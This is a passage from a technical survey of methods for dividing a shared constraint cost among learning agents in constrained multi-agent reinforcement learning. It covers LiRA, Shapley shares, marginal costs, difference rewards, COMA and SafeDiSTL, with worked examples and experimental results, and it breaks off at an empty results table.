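With equal shares, Building 1 was too cold for 314 steps and Building 2 for 232, while Building 3 was too warm for 318. LiRA assigned the two overcooled buildings larger shares of the penalty. They cooled less, and the number of steps at which they were too cold fell to 269 and 164. Total welfare rose by 4.88 thousand, about twice the average gain across the three seeds, and 91 per cent of it came from Building 1. The buildings used 89.2 kWh less in total, but the excess over the cap fell only from 25.42 to 23.78 kWh because most of the saving came when the district was already below the cap.

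This result is sensible, but equilibrium selection doesn't explain it well. All four experiments use equal welfare weights, and a building's comfort depends on its own temperature. Under the theorem's conditions, equal shares would therefore already have been best. An overcooled building also doesn't need a penalty to learn to cool less, since cooling less would increase its own reward. Two buildings stayed too cold under equal shares, which suggests that their policies had not finished learning. Training lasted only 3,600 steps (30 cycles of ten updates, with 12 steps of data per update), or about five evaluation episodes. LiRA may have helped by pushing the two unfinished policies toward less cooling, which would have increased their own rewards anyway.

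Building 3's result is harder to explain. Its share fell from 0.333 to 0.218, which should have led it to cool more, yet it cooled less. A higher multiplier could have outweighed the smaller share, but the multiplier could change only slowly. It started at 2 and changed once per cycle, by 0.05 times the difference between the average excess per step and the budget of 0.04 kWh. Over 30 cycles it could fall by at most 0.06, and it would rise by more than that only if the excess averaged more than twice the budget. For the same reason, the close match between cost and budget probably results more from the starting value than from feedback through the multiplier. A comparison with equal shares and several fixed penalties would show how much of the gain requires unequal shares.

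LiRA also used more data than equal shares, which need no copies. In each cycle, the eight copies collected 288 steps for training and evaluation, while the real policies collected 120. With the same total number of steps, an equal-share run could have trained the real policies on 3.4 times as many steps, which matters when the policies are still far from fully trained.

### Sensitivity to settings

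Cao and colleagues then varied one setting at a time in CityLearn, with the same three seeds. The main configuration uses a lookahead of two updates, eight copies and a step size of 0.05 for the shares.

| Change from the main setting | Welfare (thousands) | Excess power (kWh) |
|---|---|---|
| None | −14.51 ± 1.66 | 28.73 ± 7.48 |
| Lookahead of 3 updates | −18.13 ± 4.42 | 29.34 ± 4.67 |
| Lookahead of 4 updates | −19.03 ± 8.39 | 31.52 ± 4.20 |
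| 4 copies | −16.02 ± 4.05 | 28.91 ± 4.02 |
| 12 copies | −16.68 ± 3.87 | 29.12 ± 2.38 |
| Share step size 0.025 | −20.67 ± 7.14 | 32.97 ± 5.65 |
| Share step size 0.10 | −15.78 ± 3.76 | 32.75 ± 12.50 |

All six alternatives give lower welfare and a mean cost above the budget of 28.76. Three also do worse than equal shares, which scored −16.87.

If the shares start equal, a step size of zero would leave them equal, so halving the step size should give a result between those of equal shares and the main setting. Instead, welfare was 3.8 thousand lower than with equal shares. Using 12 copies instead of eight should make the gradient estimate more accurate, but the result was worse. Either the method responds erratically to its settings, or three seeds are too few to measure effects of this size. In both cases, the main setting's score may be optimistic because it is the best of seven on the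 same seeds. Repeating the runs on new seeds would resolve much of this uncertainty.

### Who gains and who pays

A division that maximises welfare can be unfair to the agent that bears most of the burden. In the game with weights (1, 3), the better shares raise welfare from −2 to −1.5, but agent 1's reward falls from −0.5 to −1.125. Agent 1 gives up more because the designer gave its losses a third of the weight of agent 2's. This is easy to defend if the weights only convert rewards into common units, but agent 1's owner could reasonably object if they express a view that agent 2 matters more.

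Other standards of fairness give different results. A maximin rule, which makes the worst-off agent as well off as possible, would give equal shares in this game if the two rewards are on the same scale. Hall and colleagues propose stating such a standard explicitly, then searching for the equilibrium that best meets it. One of their options is the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the agents' improvements over an agreed starting point. Measuring one agent's costs in different units doesn't change the result.

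Equal multipliers lack that property. In the charging example, both cars receive 0.5 units when their cost functions are the same. If the first car's costs are multiplied by 3, the set of equilibria does not change, but the equilibrium with equal multipliers moves to about (0.659, 0.341). Calling equal shares fair therefore assumes that a unit of loss means the same for every agent. Maximising the sum of rewards, as LiRA does in the experiments, requires the same assumption, for example that a point of comfort in Building 1 is worth as much as a point in Building 3.

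Equal shares can also conflict with common sense about who should give way. In *Generalized Nash Equilibrium Solutions in Dynamic Games With Shared Constraints*, Pustilnik and Borrelli (2025) study three cars, where car 2 must stay behind car 3. Car 3 would benefit from holding car 2 back, but with equal multipliers it spends effort driving faster to make room for car 2, which it would have no reason to do on its own.

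Designers can also set shares without maximising welfare. *Non Normalized Shared-Constraint Dynamic Games for Human-Robot Collaboration with Asymmetric Responsibility* (2025) divides responsibility between a person and a robot using a chosen coefficient between 0 and 1. *Learning Probabilistic Responsibility Allocations for Multi-Agent Interactions* (2026) instead infers a range of plausible shares from recorded behaviour, which can reproduce existing habits of giving way, including unfair ones.

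LiRA's shares are the same in every state, so a robot with a large share faces the heavier penalty even when it carries the urgent package. Cao and colleagues suggest shares that depend on the state, which could shift responsibility between buildings at times of peak demand, but the algorithm would have to learn a function instead of a few numbers. Even with better shares, each owner would have a reason to overstate its losses if the agents belong to different owners. In the charging example, the first car gets 0.659 units instead of 0.5 by appearing to lose three times as much.

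## Charging agents for the difference they made

LiRA's shares stay the same whatever the agents have just done. A designer can instead work out each agent's charge from the actions themselves, by comparing the cost that occurred with the cost that would have occurred if one agent had done something else. This requires a default action for each agent, such as waiting or switching off. If a_i⁰ is agent i's default and a_−i stands for the other agents' actions, agent i's marginal cost in a given state is

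m_i(a) = c(a) − c(a_i⁰, a_−i)

The Shapley share averages several such comparisons. Every agent starts at its default, and the agents then switch to their actual actions one at a time. Each switch changes the cost by some amount, and an agent's share is its own change averaged over all possible orders. Gopalakrishnan, Marden and Wierman (2014), in *Potential Games are Necessary to Ensure Pure Nash Equilibria*, write this average as

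φ_i = Σ_T [ |T|! (n − |T| − 1)! / n! ] × [ c(T ∪ {i}) − c(T) ]

where T runs over all groups of the other agents, and c(T) is the cost when only the agents in T have left their defaults. The shares add up to the team cost if the cost is zero when everyone takes the default.

Two simpler rules need no default. Equal division charges each agent c/n, and a broadcast charges each agent the whole of c.

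### A corridor and a tank

Suppose two robots collide if both enter a narrow corridor. The team cost is 1 if they collide and 0 otherwise, and each robot's default action is to wait. When both enter, either could have prevented the collision by waiting, so each has a marginal cost of 1. These marginal costs add up to 2, although the team cost is 1.

Suppose two pumps feed a tank, and either one can overflow it alone. The cost is 1 if at least one pump runs, and each pump's default action is to stay off. When both run, stopping only one would not prevent the overflow, so both marginal costs are 0 even though the tank overflowed.

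The Shapley shares are one half each in both cases. The second robot to enter the corridor causes the collision, and the first pump to start causes the overflow at the tank. Each agent is in that position in half of the orders.

Charges affect learning through how they change when an agent changes its action. The table shows how much an agent's charge falls if it alone stops, starting from both robots in the corridor or both pumps running.

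| Rule | Corridor: charges | Corridor: saved by stopping alone | Tank: charges | Tank: saved by stopping alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal division | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 | 0 |
| Broadcast | 1, 1 | 1 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| Marginal cost | 1, 1 | 1 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| Shapley share | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Change in the team cost | | 1 | | 0 |

A broadcast and a marginal cost always give an agent the same saving as the team. Equal division gives it half the saving in both cases, and a multiplier twice as large corrects this. No multiplier corrects the Shapley share in both cases, because it gives half the team's saving in the corridor and too much at the tank. (Gopalakrishnan and colleagues define equal division differently, splitting the cost only among the agents that use a resource. In these two cases, their version gives the Shapley shares.)

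The extra incentive at the tank can be useful. Suppose each running pump adds 0.3 to the team's reward and the multiplier is 1. With both pumps on, the penalised reward is 0.6 − 1 = −0.4, and with both off it is 0. Under a broadcast or a marginal cost, a pump that stops alone loses 0.3 in reward and its cost doesn't fall, so both keep running. The robots in the marked zone got stuck in the same way. Under Shapley shares, the first pump to stop loses the same 0.3 but lowers its cost by 0.5. The other pump then bears the whole cost of 1, so it stops too.

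But the same incentive can lead the team away from the best outcome. If the pumps add 0.9 and 0.3 to the reward, running both is best, with a penalised reward of 0.2. The second pump stops because its Shapley charge of 0.5 exceeds the 0.3 it adds. The first pump then faces a charge of 1, which exceeds the 0.9 it adds, so it stops too and the team gets 0.

### Charges that add up

No choice of formula avoids this conflict. Let p_i(a) be agent i's charge. The agent faces its full marginal effect if changing its own action always changes its charge by as much as the team cost:

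p_i(a_i, a_−i) − p_i(a_i′, a_−i) = c(a_i, a_−i) − c(a_i′, a_−i)

Then p_i − c has the same value for every action of agent i, so it can depend only on the other agents' actions. The charge must therefore have the form

p_i(a) = c(a) − D_i(a_−i)

A broadcast has D_i = 0, and a marginal cost has D_i = c(a_i⁰, a_−i). If the charges must also add up to c, then nc − Σ D_i = c, or

(n − 1) c(a) = Σ_i D_i(a_−i)

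Each term on the right leaves out one agent, so the team cost must be a sum of parts that each leave out at least one agent, with no interaction among all n at once. The converse also holds, because we can construct suitable functions D_i from any cost of this kind.

With two agents, the condition becomes c(a_1, a_2) = D_1(a_2) + D_2(a_1), so the cost must be additive. If 1 stands for acting and 0 for the default, an additive cost makes the sum c(1, 1) − c(1, 0) − c(0, 1) + c(0, 0) equal to zero. This sum is 1 in the corridor and −1 at the tank, so in either case no rule can both give the right incentives and make the agents' charges add up to the total cost.

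Both conditions can be met in more cases with three agents. Suppose three robots incur a cost of 1 for each pair that collides, so that c = c_12 + c_13 + c_23. Charging robot 1 the amount c_12 + c_13 − c_23, and the others likewise, satisfies both conditions. If only robots 2 and 3 collide, each is charged 1 and robot 1 is credited 1, for a total of 1. Robot 1 can't influence this credit, so it doesn't affect robot 1's incentives. The three buildings on the power line have no such solution. With draws of 5, 4 and 3 kW and a default of zero, no two buildings together exceed the 10 kW cap, so the whole excess comes from an interaction among all three.

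If the charges are scaled to average to the team cost, broadcasting that cost to every agent satisfies both conditions. With two agents, the only other rules that do so add a constant to one agent's broadcast charge and subtract it from the other's. Any scaled rule that shifts the cost between two agents according to their actions therefore distorts the incentives of at least one of them. Zheng and colleagues charge agents according to how sensitive the violation is to each action, and they acknowledge that conserving the cost does not make the policy gradient unbiased.

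An algorithm should update the multiplier from the team cost, whatever it charges each agent. If it used the sum of the marginal costs instead, two running pumps would register as no violation, and one collision in the corridor would count as two.

### Partners who divide their output

A related conflict in economics is free riding among agents who divide their joint output, which Holmstrom (1982) studied in *Moral Hazard in Teams*. Nobody can observe how hard each agent works, so agent i's pay s_i(x) can depend only on the total output x. If the payments always add up to x, efficient effort can't be an equilibrium. Border (2004) gives a full proof of this central result in the lecture notes *Moral hazard in teams*.

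The short argument is that an agent works efficiently only if an extra unit of output raises its pay by a full unit. With n agents, total pay would have to rise by n units, but there is only one extra unit to share. Border calls this a "fake proof" because it assumes that pay changes smoothly with output. His full proof considers a small fall in output of ε. Nobody can tell who slacked, so deterring every agent requires cutting each one's pay by about ε, or about nε in total. But if the payments add up to the output, the total cut can only be ε.

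Suppose two agents exert efforts a_1 and a_2, output is a_1 + a_2, and an effort of a costs an agent a²/2. Efficient effort is 1 each, which leaves a surplus of 1 after the cost of effort. If each agent receives half of the output, each chooses an effort of 1/2, and the surplus falls to 0.75. More generally, as *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) puts it, an agent with a share α of the output responds to only α times its effect on that output.

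Output in this example is additive, so the condition in the previous proof would allow charges that add up, with each partner keeping what it produced. Holmstrom's partners can't do this because their efforts are hidden. A training algorithm usually records every agent's action, so its difficulty comes from the interactions between agents. The economic problem becomes easier when several outputs are measured. According to *Joint Production in Teams*, if each of n agents chooses a single number, payments that add up can usually support efficient effort when there are more than n/(n − 1) outputs. Three or more agents therefore need at least two outputs, and two agents need at least three. This result requires only that the efficient actions form an equilibrium, whereas the previous proof requires the right incentive at every combination of actions.

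Holmstrom proposes adding a principal, someone outside the team who can run a payment scheme that does not balance. In Border's example, every agent gets a fixed bonus if output reaches the efficient level, and nothing otherwise. *Incentive Contracts and Peer Effects in the Workplace* (2024) describes a smoother scheme for settings without uncertainty, where each worker receives the full value of any extra output and the firm recovers the surplus through fixed payments.

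A broadcast cost with a baseline has the same structure as that contract. The charges in a training algorithm are only numbers in an update, so nobody has to finance them, and there is no economic reason for them to add up to the total cost. A designer may still want them to add up, for example to keep penalties on a familiar scale or to report each agent's responsibility to people.

### What adding up forces

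Gopalakrishnan and colleagues study a model in which each agent chooses which resources to use, trying to do as well as possible for itself. Each resource has a cost or revenue that depends on which agents use it, and a rule divides this amount among its users. The researchers ask which rules guarantee a pure Nash equilibrium (one without random choices) for every possible set of resources and available actions.

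If the shares must add up to the total cost, only Shapley shares and their weighted versions qualify, where the weights can favour some agents or put them in order of priority. Without that requirement, every qualifying rule is still a weighted Shapley rule, but for some other cost function. By a second theorem, the same rules are also weighted marginal costs, again for a suitably changed cost function.

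In the proofs, any cost is a sum of parts, each of which applies only when all members of a particular group act. The corridor's cost has a single part, which is 1 for the pair. The tank's cost has a part of 1 for each pump and a part of −1 for the pair, because the second pump does no further harm. The Shapley rule splits each part equally among its group, while the marginal-cost rule charges every member the whole part. With both pumps running, a pump's Shapley share is 1 − 1/2 = 1/2, and its marginal cost is 1 − 1 = 0.

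Shapley shares at the tank are therefore marginal costs for a different tank, where one running pump costs 1 and two together cost 1.5. Two selfish pumps charged Shapley shares behave as if they were reducing this altered cost. In the corridor, the altered cost of a collision is 1/2. Shapley shares thus add up to the true cost but give agents an incentive to reduce the altered one.

Marginal contributions always make the team's best outcome an equilibrium, but with weighted Shapley shares, even the best equilibrium in some revenue-sharing games achieves only half of the optimal total. The theorem is less restrictive for a designer with one known environment, because a rule only has to work there. It also concerns single choices by self-interested agents, so it doesn't directly cover sequences of states or agents that share a reward.

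### Changing the default

The marginal cost of an action depends on what it is compared with. The three buildings with draws of 5, 4 and 3 kW exceed the cap by 2, and the designer could choose any of these defaults:

| Default for each building | Marginal costs of A, B, C | Sum | Shapley shares of A, B, C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 kW | 2, 2, 2 | 6 | 0.67, 0.67, 0.67 | 2 |
| 3 kW | 2, 1, 0 | 3 | 1.5, 0.5, 0 | 2 |
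| 4 kW | 1, 0, −1 | 0 | 1, 0, −1 | 0 |

With a default of zero, all three buildings look equally responsible. With a default of 3 kW, building C bears no responsibility because it draws exactly that amount. With a default of 4 kW, C gets a credit for drawing less than the default. The Shapley shares add up to the actual cost minus the cost when every building draws the default, so they add up to zero in the last row.

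The choice of default doesn't affect incentives under the marginal-cost rule. If building A cuts its draw to 4 kW, the district saves 1, and A's marginal cost falls by 1 in every row. But A's Shapley share falls by only 1/3 when the default is zero, compared with 1 under either of the other defaults.

The reason is easiest to see with two agents, where agent 1's Shapley share is

φ_1 = ½ [c(a_1, a_2) − c(a_1⁰, a_2)] + ½ [c(a_1, a_2⁰) − c(a_1⁰, a_2⁰)]

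The first bracket compares agent 1's action with its default, given what agent 2 actually did. The second makes the same comparison as if agent 2 had taken its default, so half of agent 1's incentive comes from a situation that didn't occur. At the marked zone, where the cost is 1 if at least one robot enters, the true slope for a robot is 0.5 when the other enters half the time. With "stay out" as the default, the Shapley share gives a slope of ½ × 0.5 + ½ × 1 = 0.75.

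### Blame for falling short

A default can also be the best that an agent could have done. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, use this comparison for agents that share a reward. The total to explain is the gap between the best possible joint return and the actual one. An agent's marginal contribution is the largest improvement it could have made alone while the others kept their policies. The aim is to hold agents accountable and not to train them, but several of the proposed requirements also matter for training:

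- Efficiency: the blame adds up to the whole gap.
- Symmetry: agents that contribute equally to the gap get equal blame.
- Invariance: an agent gets no blame if improving its policy would never help, whichever other agents also improved.
- Performance monotonicity: an agent's blame never rises when it switches to a policy that is at least as good for the team, with the other policies fixed.

Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that no method can satisfy all four requirements. The last is weaker than requiring agents to face their full marginal effect, because blame has to move in the right direction but not necessarily by the right amount.

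Shapley blame fails the last requirement, as in this example of two robots at a junction. Robot 1 can drive straight through or take a detour that costs the team 7. Robot 2 could yield at no cost but never does, so if Robot 1 drives through, they collide at a cost of 10. The best joint policy is for Robot 1 to drive through and Robot 2 to yield, which costs nothing.

Suppose robot 1 drives through. If robot 1 improves first, it takes the detour and saves 3, and robot 2's improvement then saves the other 7. If robot 2 improves first, it saves all 10. Averaging over the two orders gives a Shapley blame of 1.5 for robot 1 and 8.5 for robot 2. Now suppose robot 1 takes the detour. Neither robot can improve the outcome alone, but together they could save 7, so each gets a blame of 3.5. Robot 1 has reduced the team's cost from 10 to 7, yet its blame has risen from 1.5 to 3.5, while its marginal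 contribution has fallen from 3 to 0.

Triantafyllou and colleagues found the same problem in a grid-world experiment. Two agents control one moving figure, and the second can override the first but incurs a penalty for doing so. The second agent learns its policy from a model of the first, so it performs best when that model is correct. Its blame was lowest in that case under marginal contribution, but not under the Shapley value.

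In a second test, at least m of four agents needed to choose a certain action, but all four chose the other. When m = 1, as in the corridor, any one agent could have met the requirement by switching, and marginal contribution assigned more total blame than the gap. When m = 2, as at the tank, no agent could have met it alone, and marginal contribution assigned no blame. The Shapley total always matched the gap.

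Triantafyllou and colleagues also propose a compromise called average participation. For every group of agents, it splits the improvement the group could have made among the members who contribute to it. The method never assigns too much blame in total and satisfies a weaker form of performance monotonicity, but it leaves some of the gap unassigned. At the tank, each pump would get a blame of 1/6, leaving two thirds unassigned.

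Invariance is the requirement a training algorithm can most easily give up, as equal division shows. Under equal division, the shares sum to the total cost, agents are treated symmetrically, and everyone's blame falls when the team improves. It fails only invariance, because it also charges agents that had no influence. Charging them would be unfair in an accident report, but in training it only adds noise, as broadcasting does.

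Blame for average performance also differs from blame for one accident. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2022) addresses the second problem by attributing responsibility for a specific event during a run.

### Difference rewards

Marginal costs entered multi-agent learning as difference rewards. In *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates*, Wolpert, Tumer and Bandari give each agent the team objective G minus a term that doesn't depend on that agent's action. This has the same form as in the proof above, so an agent that improves its own objective also improves the team's. When the subtracted term is the value of G with the agent's action replaced by a default, the subtraction removes much of the noise from the other agents.

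Some noise from the other agents usually remains. *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* notes that, in general, the agents' objectives can't all be both aligned with the team's and free of this noise. This is again because the agents' actions interact. If every agent i's charge c(a) − D_i(a_−i) depended only on its own action, the cost would have to be additive.

To compute a difference reward, the algorithm needs the cost of an outcome that did not happen. It can evaluate a known cost formula, rerun a simulator once for each agent, or learn a model of the cost. With the district's formula, this takes little computation because the trainer only has to replace one building's draw and add up the total again.

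A comparison at a single step can miss most of an agent's influence. In the earlier example where robot 2 drives a cart into a hot zone, the cost at each step depends only on where the cart already is. Replacing robot 2's current action with "stop" leaves that step's cost unchanged, so its immediate marginal cost is always zero. The subtracted term isn't free of robot 2's behaviour either, because its earlier driving determined the state in which the comparison takes place. To capture such effects, the algorithm has to compare expected future costs:

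Q_C(s, a) − Q_C(s, a_i⁰, a_−i)

where Q_C is the expected total cost after the joint action.

Wolpert and colleagues tested difference rewards on a quantity to be minimised, so their experiment is one of the closest to a problem with costs. Each agent chose a bin for one item, and the team tried to use as few bins as possible without overfilling any. After 200 steps with 20 items, agents with difference rewards used 3.32 bins on average, agents that all received the team objective used 7.84, and simulated annealing, a standard search method, used 6.00. The result supports the claim about noise because both kinds of agent had aligned objectives. But the task had no separate reward and no multiplier, so it doesn't show how the rules behave when agents trade reward against cost.

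A second experiment shows that the default affects how fast agents learn, even though it does not change their incentives. Each of 100 agents chose three of four music formats, and the team objective was their total satisfaction. Comparing each choice with "all formats" worked much better than comparing it with "no format", even though "no format" is the more natural default for measuring an agent's contribution.

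### A counterfactual baseline for costs

*Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues, 2017) removes the need to choose a default action. Its method, COMA, compares the value of an agent's action with the average value over that agent's own policy. Kahe and Kebriaei use the same baseline for the penalised return. The comparison also works with a cost critic and, unlike reweighting the cost, leaves the average gradient unchanged.

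Suppose each pump runs half the time. If both run, changing one pump's action would still leave the cost at 1, so both cost advantages are 0. If only pump 1 runs, its advantage is 1 − 1/2 = 1/2, while pump 2's is 0 because the tank overflows whether or not pump 2 runs. In the corridor, if each robot enters half the time and both enter, each gets an advantage of 1/2.

COMA's critic takes the other agents' actions as inputs and has one output for each action of agent i. For three buildings with ten power settings each, it needs ten outputs, whereas a critic with one output per joint action would need 1,000. One pass through the network gives every predicted cost needed for agent i's comparison. When actions are continuous, Foerster and colleagues suggest estimating the average from samples.

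The critic also has to be accurate for actions that the agents rarely take. If both pumps almost always run, it has little data on what happens when one or both are off, so its predictions for those cases are unreliable. Even a perfect critic would give two pumps that always run an advantage of zero, so COMA would not teach them to stop, whereas Shapley shares can.

Foerster and colleagues tested COMA on StarCraft combat, using a shared reward and no constraint. It performed better on average than the other multi-agent actor-critic methods they compared. Cost critics may be harder to train if violations are rare, because the training data then contains few examples of them.

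### Sampling Shapley shares

An exact Shapley calculation needs the cost for every group of agents. Three buildings have 8 groups, and twenty have about a million. Sampling random orders of the agents takes less computation. One order of twenty agents passes through 19 intermediate groups, so 100 orders require at most 1,900 extra cost values at each step. The estimate is noisy, though. In the corridor, one robot is charged 1 and the other 0 in each sampled order, so after 100 orders the standard error of each robot's estimated charge is 0.05.

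If actions affect later states, the algorithm must also specify how agents outside a group act for the rest of the episode. It then needs either many extra simulations or a critic that can predict the future cost for any group. According to *An Axiomatic Framework for Reinforcement Learning in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), learning so many group values has made existing Shapley methods unstable. That paper proposes training the shares to satisfy the Shapley axioms without calculating the explicit formula.

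Results for rewards also don't automatically carry over to costs. *Shapley Value Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) develops several learning algorithms for what it calls Markov convex games and applies them to an energy network. In a convex game, an agent contributes more when more agents have already joined. *A Historical Interaction-Enhanced Shapley Policy Gradient Algorithm for Multi-Agent Credit Assignment* (2025) states that the main advantage of this assumption is that the Shapley value then lies in the core, which for rewards means that no group could earn more by itself than its members receive.

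For costs, the core instead requires that no group be charged more than the cost it would cause alone. The corridor has the convex form, since the second robot adds more cost than the first. Either robot alone would cause no cost, so the core allows no charge to either. But the charges must add up to 1, so the core is empty. At the tank, the second pump adds less cost than the first, and charging each pump one half is in the core. A designer who transfers a Shapley method from rewards to costs therefore loses the stability guarantee in exactly those cases where harm requires several agents at once.

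Constrained methods have so far rarely applied either rule to the cost itself. Kushwaha and colleagues suggest charging each agent for the marginal increase in risk that it causes, but do not test the idea. *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson, 2026) uses difference rewards in a task where up to ten agents must cover a set of landmarks without colliding. Each agent's reward is the coverage the team would lose without it. The paper does not apply difference rewards to the collision cost, because the environment already reports that cost separately for each pair of agents.

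## Dividing a violation by how sensitive it is to each action

SafeDiSTL, the method of Zheng and colleagues, divides the constraint cost itself and needs no default action. The more the violation would change if an agent's action changed slightly, the larger that agent's share of the cost. This requires a measure of violation that varies smoothly with the actions, which SafeDiSTL takes from signal temporal logic.

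### Scoring a whole episode

Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for requirements on how a system behaves over time. Its basic elements are predicates, which are numbers that are zero or positive when a condition holds. For robots moving a payload, a predicate might be the distance from the payload to an obstacle minus a required clearance. Operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until" turn predicates into requirements on a whole episode, for example "the payload always keeps its clearance".

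Robustness, written ρ, is a score for how comfortably an episode meets a requirement. For "always", it is the smallest margin at any time, and if several predicates must hold together, it is the smallest margin among them. If a payload passes one obstacle with 7 cm to spare but comes 5 cm too close to another, the robustness is −0.05 m. Zheng and colleagues consider only requirements of the form "always all of these", and set the cost of an episode to

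C = max(0, −ρ)

This is the depth of the worst violation, here 0.05.

To assign this cost to particular steps, the algorithm borrows a technique from Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization*. It keeps a running maximum of the violation and charges each step only for raising it:

Δc_t = max(0, violation at step t − largest earlier violation)

Suppose the violations over five steps are 0, 2, 5, 3 and 6 cm. The worst violation so far increases by 0, 2, 3, 0 and 1 cm, and these increments add up to the overall worst violation of 6 cm. An ordinary per-step cost would add up to 16. SafeDiSTL doesn't discount the increments, because the total would then depend on when the worst violation happened.

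A drawback of the running maximum is that once the payload has been 5 cm too close, it can stay that close for the rest of the episode at no extra cost. Because future costs depend on the maximum so far, Zhao and colleagues, who designed the technique for a single agent, include it in the agent's state. SafeDiSTL gives it to the cost critics but not to the policies.

### From gradients to charges

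The algorithm next computes a sensitivity for each agent i at each step t:

z_i,t = ‖ ∂(−ρ̃) / ∂a_i,t ‖

This is the length of the gradient of the violation with respect to the agent's action. Here ρ̃ is a smoothed version of robustness. It gives some weight to every moment and the most to the worst, whereas the exact minimum usually depends on a single moment.

The gradient runs through the simulator's equations from the action to every later state, while all other recorded actions stay fixed. It therefore includes delayed physical effects, but not how teammates would have reacted.

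Dividing by the team's total sensitivity gives each agent's weight, and the weight determines its apportioned cost:

w_i,t = z_i,t / Σ_j z_j,t

c_i,t = N Δc_t w_i,t

If all sensitivities are close to zero, the agents get equal weights. The factor N makes the apportioned costs average to Δc_t, so the rule is cost-conserving.

Each agent's cost critic predicts the agent's remaining apportioned costs from its local observation and the running maximum. A separate critic uses the full state to predict the team's remaining cost, and training pulls the average of the agents' predictions towards this critic's prediction. Each agent updates its policy with A_R − λA_C^i, where A_C^i is computed from that agent's apportioned costs.

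The multiplier ignores the apportioning:

λ ← clip(λ + η (Ĉ − d)/d, 0, λ_max)

Here Ĉ is the average undivided cost of the latest episodes, η is a step size, and "clip" keeps the multiplier between zero and a fixed cap. (A later section covers a test of which cost should be used to update the multiplier.) If robots also have individual limits, such as a distance to keep from a wall, those limits have separate costs and multipliers, so dividing the payload's cost can't exempt a robot from them.

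### One step with three robots

Suppose three robots push a payload past an obstacle. The largest violation so far is 0.02 m, and at this step the payload is 0.05 m too close, so the increment is 0.03 m. Each robot's action has a forward and a sideways component. The multiplier is 10 and the reward advantage is 0.3. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the critics predicted no cost and no cost follows this step, so each cost advantage equals the apportioned cost.

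| | Robot 1 | Robot 2 | Robot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient of the violation (forward, sideways) | (0, −0.6) | (0.3, 0) | (0.08, −0.06) |
| Sensitivity | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Weight | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Apportioned cost | 0.054 | 0.027 | 0.009 |
| Combined advantage | −0.24 | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| Combined advantage with a broadcast cost | 0 | 0 | 0 |

SafeDiSTL makes robot 1's action less likely and robot 3's more likely. A broadcast cost of 0.03 would cancel the reward advantage and leave all three policies unchanged.

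The method only makes a difference if the agents' sensitivities differ. In the district with the 10 kW cap, a kilowatt counts the same from any building. If each building's action is its power draw, all three weights are therefore 1/3, and SafeDiSTL reduces to a broadcast.

### What the weights leave out

Robot 1's gradient is negative in the sideways direction, so pushing sideways reduces the violation. Even if robot 1 was already helping by pushing that way, it is still assigned the largest share of the violation, because the weights use the gradient's length, which has no sign. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the weights ignore direction and leave a correction to future work.

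This does less harm than a single step suggests. Suppose that, with the same weights, the increment would have been 0.05 if robot 1 had pushed forward instead of sideways. Its apportioned cost would then have been 0.09 instead of 0.054. Over many episodes, its critic can learn that pushing sideways leads to a lower cost. The difference of 0.036 is also larger than the 0.02 difference under a broadcast cost. As long as the weights stay constant, the rule multiplies each agent's incentive by Nw_i, which is 1.8 for robot 1 and 0.3 for robot 3.

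But an agent's action can also change the weights. Suppose robot 1 lets go of the payload, which drops its sensitivity to zero and raises the increment to 0.04. The rule then assigns 0.09 to robot 2, 0.03 to robot 3 and nothing to robot 1, so robot 1 has reduced its own cost by 0.054 by making the violation worse. This is the distortion described earlier for rules that shift a fixed total between agents, and it biases the policy gradient even though the total cost is conserved.

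Timing causes a similar problem. Suppose robot 2 shoves the payload towards an obstacle at step 100 and then backs away, and the payload hits the obstacle at step 140. Robot 2's sensitivity at step 100 may be large, but it is multiplied by a cost increment of zero. The cost arises at step 140, when only the robots still touching the payload have much influence, so the method assigns the cost to them. The sensitivities used at that step measure only the effects of actions from then on, so they can't assign the cost to an agent whose earlier action led to the collision.

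The sensitivities also depend on the smoothing. SafeDiSTL weights each step in proportion to exp(−βg), where g is the margin at that step and β controls the sharpness. Suppose 10 steps of a 500-step episode violate the limit equally and the other 490 have 5 cm more margin. With β at 100 per metre, the 10 violating steps get 75 per cent of the total weight. With β at 20 per metre, they get only 5 per cent, so an early action's sensitivity mostly measures its influence on steps that don't violate the limit.

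Longer episodes make this dilution worse. *SparseMax-∂STL* (Damera, Matheu and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect with a closely related smoothing, for a simulated robot arm working beside a person. The weight on the violating moments fell from 0.22 to 0.04 as the task grew from 10 to 80 seconds. The paper's alternative gives a weight of exactly zero to moments far enough from the worst one, and kept all the weight on the violation. The paper also shows that the usual smoothing can give a positive score to an episode that violates an "until" requirement. SafeDiSTL avoids that problem because it computes the cost from the exact robustness and uses the smoothed version only for the weights.

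Computing the gradient requires differentiating the simulator's equations, which is difficult where objects collide and slide against each other. Zheng and colleagues suggest changing each action component slightly and rerunning the simulation instead. With three robots and two action components each, this would take six reruns for every step with a positive increment.

### Transport, navigation and traffic

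Zheng and colleagues tested SafeDiSTL on three tasks, with six training seeds per method.

In the transport task, three robots push a heavy package to a goal around one, two or three obstacles while keeping it at least 2 cm clear of them. An episode is a safe success if the package reaches the goal without breaking this limit.

In the navigation task, four agents pass through two staggered gaps to a shared destination. They must stay close enough to remain in radio contact, directly or through one another. All four must also be at the destination for the last 20 of 250 steps.

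The traffic task has six outer regions that send vehicles to one another through a shared centre. Each agent controls how fast its region lets vehicles in. The centre should never hold more than about 8,786 vehicles, the point at which congestion cuts its flow to one vehicle per second. The reward is the number of completed trips.

Training took 15 million simulation steps for transport and navigation and 20 million for traffic. The table gives means and standard deviations across seeds.

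| Task and measure | MAPPO (no constraint) | MACPO | MAPPO-Lagrangian | SafeDiSTL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
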